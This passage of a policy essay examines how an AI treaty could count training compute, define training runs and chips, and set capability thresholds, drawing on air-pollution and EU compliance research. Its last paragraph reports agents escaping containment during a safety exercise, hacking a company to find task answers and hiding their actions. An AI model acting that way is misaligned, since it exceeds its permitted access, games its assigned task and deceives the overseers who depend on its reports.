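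For time lags, he asked whether the parties had enough time and whether unexpected events had upset their plans. They had eleven years, which he considered adequate. To check for unexpected events, he compared energy use in the countries that missed their NOx targets with projections scientists had made for the negotiators in 1999. He also checked how much the emissions estimates had changed in later revisions. Unexpected developments explained only a small part of the non-compliance. However, his energy data were rough, because the projections gave only total consumption and some fuels produce much more NOx than others.

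Norway's figures show how large the revisions could be. In 2002 an improved calculation method showed that the country was emitting more NOx than it had thought and needed to cut emissions by 30 percent (Statistics Norway's *NOX emissions higher than expected*). In May 2006 it was about 60,000 tonnes over its ceiling of 156,000, according to Statistics Norway's *Considerable NOX reductions necessary* (2006). Nine months later, Statistics Norway's *21 per cent cut in NOX emissions required by 2010* (2007) put the gap at 41,000 tonnes, a decrease due largely to further improvements in the method. Revisions of this size could decide whether a country close to its limit was in breach, but Norway was far over its limit by any of these methods.

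### Why Norway missed its target

Norway had a clear obligation, plenty of money and a competent civil service. *Does capacity increase compliance?* (2020), a later article by Tveit, reports that experts warned the government early and repeatedly that it would miss the NOx target. A 1999 study estimated that compliance would cost a modest 200–300 million kroner a year. Officials proposed a NOx tax several times, but ministers turned it down. Meanwhile, the government sped up licences for oil and gas production, which emits a lot of NOx, and made more companies eligible for tax deductions on exploration.

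Tveit interviewed Harald Rensvik, the top civil servant in the environment ministry from 1996 to 2011. Rensvik said that attempts to cut NOx repeatedly met opposition from economic interests with support at the highest political level. This is the account of one senior official from the ministry that lost, so it isn't neutral, but it fits the government's decisions.

Enforcement theory seems to explain Norway's behaviour until 2007, when the country introduced the NOx tax. Tveit found that the new policies cost Norway more than it stood to gain from them, and the protocol contained no penalty that could have made up the difference. He suggests that ministers weighed the costs and put off acting while 2010 was far away, but felt more bound by their promise as the deadline approached.

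A time lag therefore contributed to Norway's breach, in the sense that the measures came too late to work by 2010. But the government caused most of the delay by letting about eight of its eleven years pass before acting seriously, so extra time might have helped little.

The Gothenburg results undermine any claim that breaches come only from ambiguity, incapacity or time lags, but they are much weaker evidence of how much these causes matter elsewhere. The treaty's targets were unambiguous, so the results can't show how ambiguity affects compliance. They are also a limited test of time lags and incapacity, because the deadline was generous and most of the parties had at least moderately capable governments. Under the managerial theory, incapacity should matter more in countries like the Comoros than in Norway.

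### Can capable states comply less?

Tveit's 2020 article extended the test of capacity to five European air-pollution treaties, covering 31 states and 176 national targets over three decades. He took account of how ambitious each target was, which partly answers the objection that states comply because treaties ask little of them. Germany's 2010 target for NOx, for instance, required a large cut, because its emissions in 1999 were 83 percent above that level.

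More capable states again did worse. In his first model, a one-point increase in government effectiveness was associated with a result 10.8 percentage points worse relative to the target. The scale runs from about −2.5 to 2.5, and one point is roughly the difference between Finland and Portugal. The relationship was negative in all twelve of his main models, though it was not statistically significant in one and only weakly significant in two others.

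Tveit argues that a capable state is good at whatever its government wants most. Norway had skilled officials who knew how to reduce NOx, but the skilled officials helping the oil industry to grow had more political support. If he is right, capacity should improve compliance only when the government makes compliance a priority. This is plausible, but Tveit could not test it because he had no measure of governments' intentions for the other 30 states.

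At least part of the pattern may be due to industrial decline. Some of the less capable states were former communist countries, where emissions fell because factories closed, as happened with Russia's CFCs, so they could meet a target almost by accident. The result holds in those of Tveit's models that control for economic growth, but national income is a poor guide to which power stations shut down. These figures therefore don't establish that better administration makes states break treaties.

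### Breaches of EU law

EU law partly avoids the problem of states choosing treaties that are easy to comply with. It takes effect without ratification by each country, and on many subjects a majority can outvote a government that objects. The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes to a government it suspects of a breach. If the reply doesn't satisfy it, the Commission sends a "reasoned opinion", the first official finding of a violation, and can then take the case to the European Court of Justice. A state that ignores the court's judgment can face a second case and a fine.

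*Obstinate and Inefficient. Why Member States Do Not Comply with European Law* (Börzel, Hofmann and colleagues, 2010) uses more than 6,300 violations to test the enforcement and managerial theories and the idea that states obey rules they consider legitimate. States with efficient bureaucracies broke the law less often, but richer states did not. This finding supports the managerial theory's emphasis on administration, but not the idea that money alone makes states comply.

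Börzel (2021), in *Why Noncompliance*, returned to the question with a database of more than 13,300 violations recorded between 1978 and 2019. The database began with internal data that Commission officials gave her after she noticed that the Commission's published totals did not match its lists of individual cases. They shared the data on condition that she did not use her own count.

Her main analysis covers the fifteen older member states from 1979 to 2012, with 440 observations, each for one country in one year. It relates the number of reasoned opinions a country received each year to its characteristics the year before. The percentages below follow from her coefficients.

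| Characteristic | Change in reasoned opinions for each extra point |
|---|---|
| Voting power in the EU's Council | 7.4% more |
| Quality of the bureaucracy | 3.9% fewer |
| Public opposition to EU membership | 2.0% fewer |
| Income per head | 0.4% fewer (not statistically significant) |

The characteristics are measured on different scales, so the percentages do not show which one matters most. But a country that scored ten points higher on Börzel's bureaucracy scale would receive about a third fewer reasoned opinions, all else being equal.

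The evidence on voting power points towards the enforcement theory. Börzel's earlier work found that Denmark and Portugal tended to give in early, while Italy, France and Germany delayed and often let cases go to court. Large states can better afford the penalties. Börzel, Hofmann and Panke likewise report in *Policy Matters But How?* (2011) that power and capacity together explain a good part of whether breaches occur and how quickly states correct them.

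The result for public opposition is more surprising. Börzel argues that governments with sceptical voters can bargain for laws that are easier to comply with, by telling their partners that the public won't accept anything tougher. If she is right, some good compliance in the EU also comes from less demanding laws. Alternatively, the Commission may avoid confronting countries where the EU is already unpopular. Reasoned opinions record only the breaches that the Commission knows about and decides to pursue, and Börzel accepts that these may be a small and unknown share of the total.

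The central and eastern European countries that joined in the 2000s have complied better on average than older members with similarly weak administrations, which also complicates the argument that incapacity causes non-compliance. A good bureaucracy seems to help, but a country with a weak one does not necessarily have a bad record.

Her statistics contain no direct measure of ambiguity, but she observes that governments accused of a breach usually argue that the law doesn't cover their case or dispute the Commission's view of what it requires. Ambiguity might cause many breaches, or it might be the most convenient defence. Researchers would need internal papers like those on the Krasnoyarsk radar to find out how many of these governments believed their own arguments. The EU at least has a court that can decide what the law means.

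The evidence on time lags is indirect but somewhat better. Breaches of EU law have declined since the mid-1990s, mainly because governments have become better at turning EU directives into national law. A directive sets a goal and leaves each country to write the necessary legislation. Börzel attributes much of the improvement to the fact that more directives now amend existing rules instead of introducing new ones, so governments have less to change at home. That fits the managerial view that large domestic changes are difficult to finish on time, but it also fits the enforcement view, because governments have less reason to resist smaller changes.

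### Combining help with penalties

The political scientist Jonas Tallberg argued in 2002 that the EU gets good results by combining managerial and enforcement methods. The Commission first discusses a problem with the government concerned, and many cases end there, but both sides know that an unresolved case can go to court and end in fines.

Tveit's research on air pollution suggests that a clear target alone is not enough. A European protocol of 1988 required its parties to hold their NOx emissions at the 1987 level, and he found that it had little if any effect. EU directives, by contrast, considerably reduced emissions in the member states between 1989 and 1996. The directives came with both assistance and penalties, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

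*What Factors are Associated with Multilateral Environmental Agreement Noncompliance*, a doctoral dissertation at Virginia Tech, found that officials who work on environmental treaties overwhelmingly associated breaches with too little consultation between ministries in their own governments, especially during the negotiations. A foreign ministry may promise something that the agriculture ministry has no plan or wish to deliver. Officials may prefer to blame poor coordination rather than bad faith, but their answer is consistent with Börzel's finding that organisation matters more than wealth. It also fits Norway quite well, except that the ministries there knew about the conflict and the politicians chose a side.

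A study described in The Loop's *Not just carrots and sticks* looked for combinations of conditions under which states carry out environmental obligations. Its cases ranged from hazardous waste to marine protection and involved both strong courts and cooperative committees. Several approaches worked, but each only in particular circumstances. This may be why estimates of the average effect of capacity or enforcement have been mixed.

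Incapacity has the best support of the managerial theory's three explanations, provided that it means a poorly organised administration and not just a lack of money. It mainly explains breaches where the government wants to comply and the treaty requires a lot of administrative work, such as collecting data or writing and applying new regulations. Time lags are a plausible explanation when a treaty demands large domestic changes by an early deadline, but Norway had a generous deadline and wasted the time. Ambiguity has the weakest statistical support, mostly because few studies have measured it. The Gothenburg Protocol contained no ambiguity to measure, and in EU cases it is still unclear how often governments misread the rules and how often they only claim to have misread them.

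## Could states agree on how to count compute and what a training run is?

The Gothenburg Protocol's ceilings caused no disputes over meaning because they were plain amounts in tonnes. Norway's statisticians could revise their estimate of the country's emissions without anyone disputing what an emission was. A compute threshold is also a number, but there is no general agreement on which operations count towards an AI model's total. Two honest governments could therefore look at the same project and disagree about whether it exceeded a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP.

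### One project, several totals

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Their parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts. Engineers commonly estimate training compute like this:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes roughly four more operations. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these the formula counts only the parameters in use.

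Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters (10¹¹) to predict text, a stage called pre-training, using 15 trillion tokens (1.5 × 10¹³). The formula gives 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under a threshold of 10²⁵. The developer then uses 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training favours whatever led to good answers. The total is now 1.1 × 10²⁵. The developer had also used an older model to write some of the training text, which took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Including that brings the total to 1.4 × 10²⁵. The computation and the resulting model are the same under all three counts, so whether the project crossed the threshold depends only on the counting rule.

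Even the figure for pre-training can be disputed. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them when needed. If they recalculate everything, each parameter needs about eight operations per token instead of six, which raises the pre-training total from 9 × 10²⁴ to 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. An engineer working from the model's size would report the lower number, while one reading counters on the chips would report the higher. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has such counters, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

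The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the EU AI Act let developers estimate compute from either the hardware or the model's design, and accept an estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 percent. That margin is sensible for a regulator, but it means that a reported 8 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations could be 1.04 × 10²⁵. If a treaty banned everything above 10²⁵, its parties would need to decide whether such a developer had complied.

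### Where a training run begins and ends

The narrowest definition of a training run is one continuous job on one set of chips. Pre-training and reinforcement learning in the example would then be separate runs of 9 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, both within the limit. A broader definition covers everything that changes the model's parameters, from their random starting values to the released version, which gives a total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The definition could also include work that shapes the model without changing its parameters, such as generating its training data.

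The most workable rule is probably to count all the operations used to change a model's parameters, as long as the count stays with the model. Each saved copy would carry a record of those operations, and anyone who trained it further would add to that record. Pausing the work, renaming the model or moving it to another data centre would not change the count.

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the law firm Orrick's guide, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), that total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialised set of data), reinforcement learning or other material modification. A recital to the EU AI Act likewise counts the computation used for everything meant to improve the model's capabilities "prior to deployment",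 including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

The words "prior to deployment" could cause disputes in a treaty. Developers now keep training models after release, so a company might release an early version just below the threshold and argue that later training doesn't count. Regulators could reply that each update is a new deployment. California's wording avoids this argument, but under it a model that receives small updates for years will eventually cross the threshold, even if no single update matters much.

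There are good reasons to count reinforcement learning as well as pre-training. In December 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, published data showing how much training after pre-training can add to a model's capabilities. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet did almost equally well on the standard measure of pre-training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, warned that limiting only pre-training could push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

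Reinforcement learning also raises the smaller question of whether to count the compute used on discarded attempts. The model may write thousands of attempts at a problem, and the developer may use only a few of them to adjust its parameters. If the rule leaves out the rest, a project that relies heavily on trial and error will appear much smaller than it was.

### Data that other models produced

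Synthetic data is training material that an AI model generates. The EU counts the compute used to generate it, while SB 53 does not list that compute. Counting it raises the total in the invented example from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

Including the compute used to generate synthetic data seems reasonable when the developer generates the data for one particular model. It is harder to decide what to count when the same data helps to train three models. Adding the full 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to each model's total would count the work three times, but dividing it equally would let a developer lower each total by starting extra projects. A developer might also buy the data from another company, or it might collect answers that an existing model had already given to customers, so that generating the data took no extra compute.

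Distillation makes the same difficulty much larger. A developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher", and the student can end up far more capable than expected from its own training compute. Suppose the teacher took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and the student took 10²⁴. If the teacher's training counts, the student exceeds a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP about tenfold. If it doesn't, the student is well under the limit, and the developer can use the same teacher to train more students that also comply.

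Neither answer is satisfactory. If the teacher model's compute isn't counted, developers can use distillation to get round the limit, and Ansari lists distillation among the techniques that existing rules cannot reliably detect. Counting it is difficult because a company that distils a competitor's model from its public answers usually doesn't know how much compute the competitor used. The company's government would then be responsible for a figure held by a company in another country. A treaty might do better to regulate distillation from the largest models directly than to include the teacher's compute in a count of operations.

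### Failed runs, merged models and modified models

Training often goes wrong. A developer may notice that a model has stopped improving, return to a saved copy from a week earlier and repeat the work with different settings. If the developer in the example repeated a tenth of pre-training, it would use another 0.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, bringing the pre-training total to 9.9 × 10²⁴. Repeating another tenth would bring the total above 10²⁵ without making the finished model more capable.

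Whether to count the repeated work depends on what the limit is for. If governments want to prevent very capable models, they should probably leave out work that contributed nothing to the final parameters. If they want to slow a country's whole AI effort, they should count failures and the many small experiments that precede a large project, because developers learn from both. Excluding failures would also let a company cheat by declaring a run abandoned and secretly keeping the saved copy.

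Merging models can lead to double counting. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, makes two copies, trains each with another 10²⁴ FLOP and then averages their parameters into one model. Adding the two copies' totals gives 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but this counts the base model's training twice, and counting it once gives 9 × 10²⁴. The lower figure is the right measure of the work done, but the treaty has to specify it, and an inspector would need to know that the copies came from the same base model.

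Companies also modify models that others have trained. The Commission's guidelines treat a company as the provider of a new model only if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the invented model, at 1.4 × 10²⁵, the cutoff would be about 4.7 × 10²⁴. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. This rule is crude, but a company can apply it even without the original figure.

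SB 53 is less clear for companies in this position. Because its compute total includes the original training, a small firm that materially changed someone else's 10²⁶-operation model could arguably count as having developed a frontier model itself. The heaviest duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the ambiguity may not matter much in California, but it would matter in a treaty that banned such models.

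### Operations, chips and clusters

An "operation" also varies in size. Computers can store a number in 16 bits or, less precisely, in 8 bits. An H100 performs about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. SB 53 counts integer and floating-point operations without weighting them, so multiplying two 8-bit numbers counts the same as multiplying two 16-bit numbers. A developer can apply this rule easily, but an inspector who knew only how many chips had run, and for how long, could misjudge the number of operations by a factor of two.

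American export rules for chips use a different measure, total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of each operation. An H100 scores about the same in either format. Measuring training compute this way would remove most of the difference between formats, but every existing FLOP threshold would have to be converted before it could be used.

A treaty that restricts chips, or the places that hold them, needs further definitions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement that would ban concentrations of more than 16 "H100-equivalents" outside monitored facilities. Its four lead authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants a worldwide halt to developing AI far more capable than people. Measuring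 in equivalents is better than counting processors, because manufacturers can change what they count as one processor. In 2025 Nvidia announced a rack with 144 graphics processors by counting each piece of silicon separately, although under its earlier practice the number would have been 72.

The number of H100 equivalents still depends on the number format. Nvidia's newer Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast in 8 bits as in 16, according to a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) by Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the compute behind AI models. The usual ratio is 2, so a Rubin chip counts as 2.2 times as many H100s if the parties compare speeds in 8 bits rather than 16. A government with many Rubin chips would presumably prefer 16 bits, which would give it a lower count.

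An agreement must also name the types of chip it covers, as *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out. The paper analyses specialised AI chips and leaves out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors, but it leaves open whether these could also be used to violate an agreement. Consumer graphics cards can train AI models too, so excluding them creates a gap, but including them would mean that many private households own a controlled technology.

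States would also have to agree on when separate chips count as one cluster. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required reports on clusters in a single data centre that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second and had connections faster than 100 gigabits a second. That definition was reasonable when large training projects needed all their chips close together, but developers can now spread some training over several sites with slower connections.

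A treaty's definition of a cluster affects whether it covers small sites. Sixteen H100s running at half their top 16-bit speed for a year would perform about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, well below the 10²⁴ the MIRI draft would allow. Five such sites training one model together would exceed that limit. If the treaty defines a cluster by location, each site is legal, and the only breach is the joint training run. A definition based on whether the chips work together would cover all five sites, but someone would have to see the network traffic to apply it.

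### The thresholds in laws and proposals

Governments and researchers have chosen very different compute thresholds. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, suggested a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP and a limit on how fast finished systems may run.

| Text | Threshold (FLOP) | What applies above it |
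|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft agreement | 10²² | Approval and monitoring |
| EU guidelines | 10²³ | One sign that a model is "general-purpose" |
| MIRI draft agreement | 10²⁴ | Ban |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumed systemic risk, with extra duties |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | 10²⁶ | Reports to the government |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Duties on frontier developers |
| Aguirre's proposal | 10²⁷ | Ban |

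Disputes over counting are minor for most projects. The example's total changes by a little over half between the narrowest and broadest counts, while the two proposed bans differ by a factor of a thousand. A project of 10²³ FLOP would stay below a 10²⁵ limit whichever counting rule was used. But companies tend to design their projects around legal limits, as navies did with tonnage, and the projects most likely to cause a dispute will be just below the limit.

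Some existing models are close to the training compute limit proposed in the MIRI draft. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Both exceed the limit, but by a small enough factor that several generous counting choices could hide most of the excess in a future model of that size.

None of these texts settles every item. The EU has gone furthest in defining what to include, perhaps because its guidelines need only explain an existing law to companies under its own authority. SB 53 has a short definition that is fairly strict about later training. The MIRI draft sets a firm number but leaves some definitions to annexes, which are easier to revise than a treaty's main text as the technology changes. Annexes also let governments sign before they know exactly what they have promised. The same uncertainty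 is why the ABM Treaty's meaning had to be worked out through agreed statements and years of argument.

### Does compute still track what matters?

Precise counting is useful only if training compute indicates how dangerous a model is. Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. backslashN reports that the company clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Without that clarification, the figure could have been read as either including or excluding reinforcement learning, which illustrates how ambiguous a compute count can be.

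Nesov's estimates show how outsiders can go wrong. He had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, based on assumptions about hardware and the prices the company charged. After Kaplan's article, he reduced the number of parameters in use from 650 billion to 450 billion, and the number of training tokens per parameter from 120 to 60. With these new figures, the standard formula (6 × parameters in use × training tokens) gives about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 3 × 10²⁶.

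Neither assumption changed by more than a factor of two, but the total fell by a factor of four because a smaller model also needs fewer tokens. He also now thinks the company probably trained in 16 bits instead of 8. The new figure is still a guess, but a government that had relied on the old one to enforce a 10²⁶ limit might have accused Anthropic of using three times the permitted compute when it was within the limit. An error of that size is much larger than the whole disagreement over reinforcement learning and synthetic data in the invented example.

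The disclosure also weakens the case for 10²⁶ as a threshold. *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, points out that some highly capable models may fall outside SB 53 for this reason. It adds that Anthropic had already recommended in June 2026 lowering the threshold for large developers to a tenth of its current level. The company was therefore asking for a rule that would cover more of its own models, which makes its low figures a little easier to believe.

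backslashN called the news really bad for international agreements that depend on checking compute. Nesov was less gloomy. He noted that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, had made the claim only about "most" of the year's Claude models, so the largest ones may well have used more. If one of these took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and better methods have since cut the requirement to a third, matching it would still take 10²⁶. At half the H100's top 16-bit speed, that means about 23,000 chips working for 100 days. Few organisations have so many, and hiding them would be difficult.

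Kaplan still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, but a fixed amount of it yields more capability each year. Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ would not have stopped any of the models that Kaplan put under 10²⁶. The MIRI limit would have ruled out far more, but a project of 10²⁴ FLOP needs only about 230 H100s for 100 days, so enforcing the limit would mean looking for much smaller projects. Scher and colleagues accept that models trained at their limit will keep improving, and would therefore also restrict research on better training methods, but "research that advances towards superintelligence" is much vaguer than a number of operations.

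Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a system that does not divide compute into runs. Each company would log all its computing in hours of chip use and label every job by purpose, and a government could then limit the share that goes into making AI more capable. Dean and Larsen consider the basic version too easy to manipulate, but argue that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat.

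This removes the argument over where one run ends, and failed runs need no special rule, but the parties have to agree on which jobs improve capabilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, admit that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect definition. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does. They concede that this would meet all their requirements, but they prefer a narrower rule so that companies can still use compute for safety and for serving customers. When in doubt, they would count an activity, because wrongly including a harmless job does less damage than missing a dangerous one.

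### Could a technical body settle the rules?

A treaty could leave some of these questions to a technical body with the power to issue binding counting rules. The Montreal Protocol is an encouraging precedent because it gives each chemical an agreed weight and allows adjustments without ratification. The MIRI draft also includes a technical body, under a council that the United States and China would lead.

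Such a body could probably end disputes where agreeing on an answer matters more than which answer is chosen. It could decide that a recalculated result doesn't count, that two merged copies share one base, or that everyone must compare chips at 16-bit precision. It could publish a list of covered chips and update it when Nvidia releases a new chip. It could also rule on an unusual project in advance, so that the developer would know how the rules applied before using months of computing time.

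California has useful tests for definitions of this kind. When its Department of Technology reviews the terms in SB 53, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the answer is simple to work out, and whether outsiders can check it (California Department of Technology, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*). The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*).

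The tests can conflict. A rule that counts failed runs makes it harder to tell early on whether a project will exceed the threshold, because a developer doesn't know beforehand how many runs will fail. The body could reduce this problem by requiring notice well before the threshold, for example at a third of it, and by counting doubtful items unless the developer shows that they contributed nothing. Some legal projects would then face unnecessary scrutiny, but fewer projects would exceed the threshold by accident.

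Rules that favour one side would be harder to agree on. A country whose companies distil foreign models would resist counting the teacher's compute, and the country that trained the teachers might insist on it. If the United States and China each had a veto, the body could end up as powerless as the Standing Consultative Commission was to settle the dispute between the narrow and broad readings of the ABM Treaty. Majority voting would avoid deadlock, but neither government seems likely to let others decide which of its AI projects are legal.

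A counting rule also can't establish what a company did. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical way to check them. Once the rule on failed runs is clear, a government can't claim to have misunderstood it. But other countries may suspect that a run reported as abandoned supplied the parameters for the next model, and the evidence will be on the developer's computers.

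## Could an obligation be defined by what an AI system can do?

Governments worry that a model will help somebody make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network, or that it will escape its developer's control. A rule based on capability would address these worries directly. It would cover a dangerous distilled model that stayed under a compute limit and exempt a large but mediocre one. It also wouldn't need revising whenever developers found a way to train equally capable models with less compute.

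Few drafters rely on capability alone. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals for AI treaties and found that most regulate models by training compute. The campaign group PauseAI would also regulate models expected to be more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, but it concedes that capabilities are hard to predict and that this part of its rule may be hard to enforce. Another proposal would ban models above an "unacceptable" level of risk without quantifying that level.

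### What a test result depends on

Whether a model is judged able to break into a network depends partly on how evaluators test it. A model that can run code and read the error messages will do better than one that can only describe an attack. Evaluators can spend an afternoon or several months on elicitation, which means drawing out a model's abilities with better instructions, extra tools or further training. Scholefield and colleagues note that rewording the prompts can change results significantly. Evaluators must also decide whether to test the public version, whose safeguards may make it refuse to hack anything, or a version without them.

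Test results also depend on the computing budget during the test. *More compute, more capability*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, varied the number of tokens that models could use on each task. For about 8 percent of the institute's narrow hacking tasks, models succeeded only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens, and some of those tasks took up to 50 million. No model completed The Last Ones, a longer exercise on a simulated network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, until it had a budget of at least 30 million tokens.

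Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token budget cuts off the longest ones first. The institute estimates that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. The long tasks are also the ones that would matter most to a treaty. The budget matters less where a model can't check its own work. On a set of health questions, for example, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget.

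### Two honest evaluators

AISI also estimated each model's time horizon for hacking, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the model succeeds 80 percent of the time.

| Token budget per task | One recent model | The most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | about 40 minutes | about 2 hours |
| 50 million | about 4 hours | about 14 hours |

Suppose a treaty restricted any model with a time horizon above eight hours. An evaluator who allowed 2.5 million tokens would report that the best models were well under the limit, and another who allowed 50 million would report that they were far over it. Neither would have lied or made a mistake. A government that wanted its own model to pass could choose the smaller budget and defend it as normal practice, because AISI used it in earlier research.

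A model's measured capability also depends on how many attempts it gets. If a model succeeds on one attempt in ten, an evaluator who gives it ten independent attempts has a 65 percent chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). The 65 percent figure is arguably the right one if the concern is a hacker who needs to get in only once. But a treaty that said only that a model "can" complete the task would let the evaluator choose the number of attempts.

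Even when evaluators agree on a score, they may disagree about what it means. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For instance, a model that can answer questions about biology may still be unable to help a novice build a weapon. AISI's results weaken the first claim, since a model may fail only because it ran out of tokens.

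### "Systemic risk" in the EU

The EU AI Act defines "systemic risk" by capability, although it is usually described as a compute rule. A model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which, Ansari explains, the Act presumes in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act defines these capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the standard moves as the technology improves. Developers can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

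DeepSeek-R1 shows how uncertain this can be. Its estimated training compute was below the threshold, but when it was released in January 2025 it was close to the best American models at mathematics and programming. Whether it matched "the most advanced" models would have depended on the tests used, and a year later it plainly didn't. A treaty with this wording could therefore cover a model at its release and stop covering it later, even though the model had not changed.

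Critics of the EU rule mainly object that it will cover too much. Ansari cites researchers who would raise the threshold to 10²⁶, because the compute used to train leading models has been doubling about every six months and a fixed threshold covers more ordinary models each year. The practical case for the rule is that training on this scale needs chips and electricity that outsiders can detect and count. The capability definition then lets regulators deal with exceptions.

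### "Superintelligence" and its precursors

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which the US Congress has not passed. Its definition of superintelligence had changed within weeks. Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The introduced text covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). A system that matched people at nearly everything but surpassed them at little would fall under the first definition but perhaps not the second.

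OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is hard to place under either version. It programs better than most people, but whether it outperforms them in "most domains" depends on how human thinking is divided into domains. A model that is good at science gets credit for three domains if mathematics, physics and chemistry are listed separately, but the same model may not meet the definition if science is a single domain and teaching a child, running a meeting and calming an angry customer are each listed separately. The definition also needs to specify whether "human" means an average adult or the best expert in each field.

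The bill's other definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This is much closer to what the sponsors fear, but no evaluator can test for it directly. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, a lawyer's essay on proposals to ban human-level AI, points out that a rule defined by human extinction can't apply until it is too late. The bill refers to an ability instead of an outcome, so it could apply before a catastrophe, but regulators would still have to infer the ability from smaller signs.

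That is presumably why the bill also bans "precursor" traits. It lists six and bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include deceiving humans, modifying its own functions and giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

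Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is hard to classify under the weapons trait. Biologists use it to study diseases and develop drugs, but understanding proteins better could also help somebody design a toxin. Casar told reporters he was excited about AI's potential for medical breakthroughs, so he presumably doesn't want to ban AlphaFold. The bill's wording, as reported, doesn't make clear how much help counts as uplift, or whether the system has to be intended for weapons.

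The traits also seem to cover the leading AI models already in use. Reason notes that the sponsors' own press release described today's models as able to hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI", and both abilities are on the list. It adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, also thought the proposal went too far, though he wrote *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* before the full text was available. He supports a federal AI agency and could accept a temporary pause, but not a permanent ban by one country.

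The sponsors can reply that they mean to cover current systems. Roll Call quotes Sanders as saying that it would be irresponsible to let companies build more advanced products when their leaders admit they are losing control. He had a recent example. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing. The lawyer's essay supports banning precursors as well, arguing that nuclear treaties worked by banning concrete steps towards a weapon.

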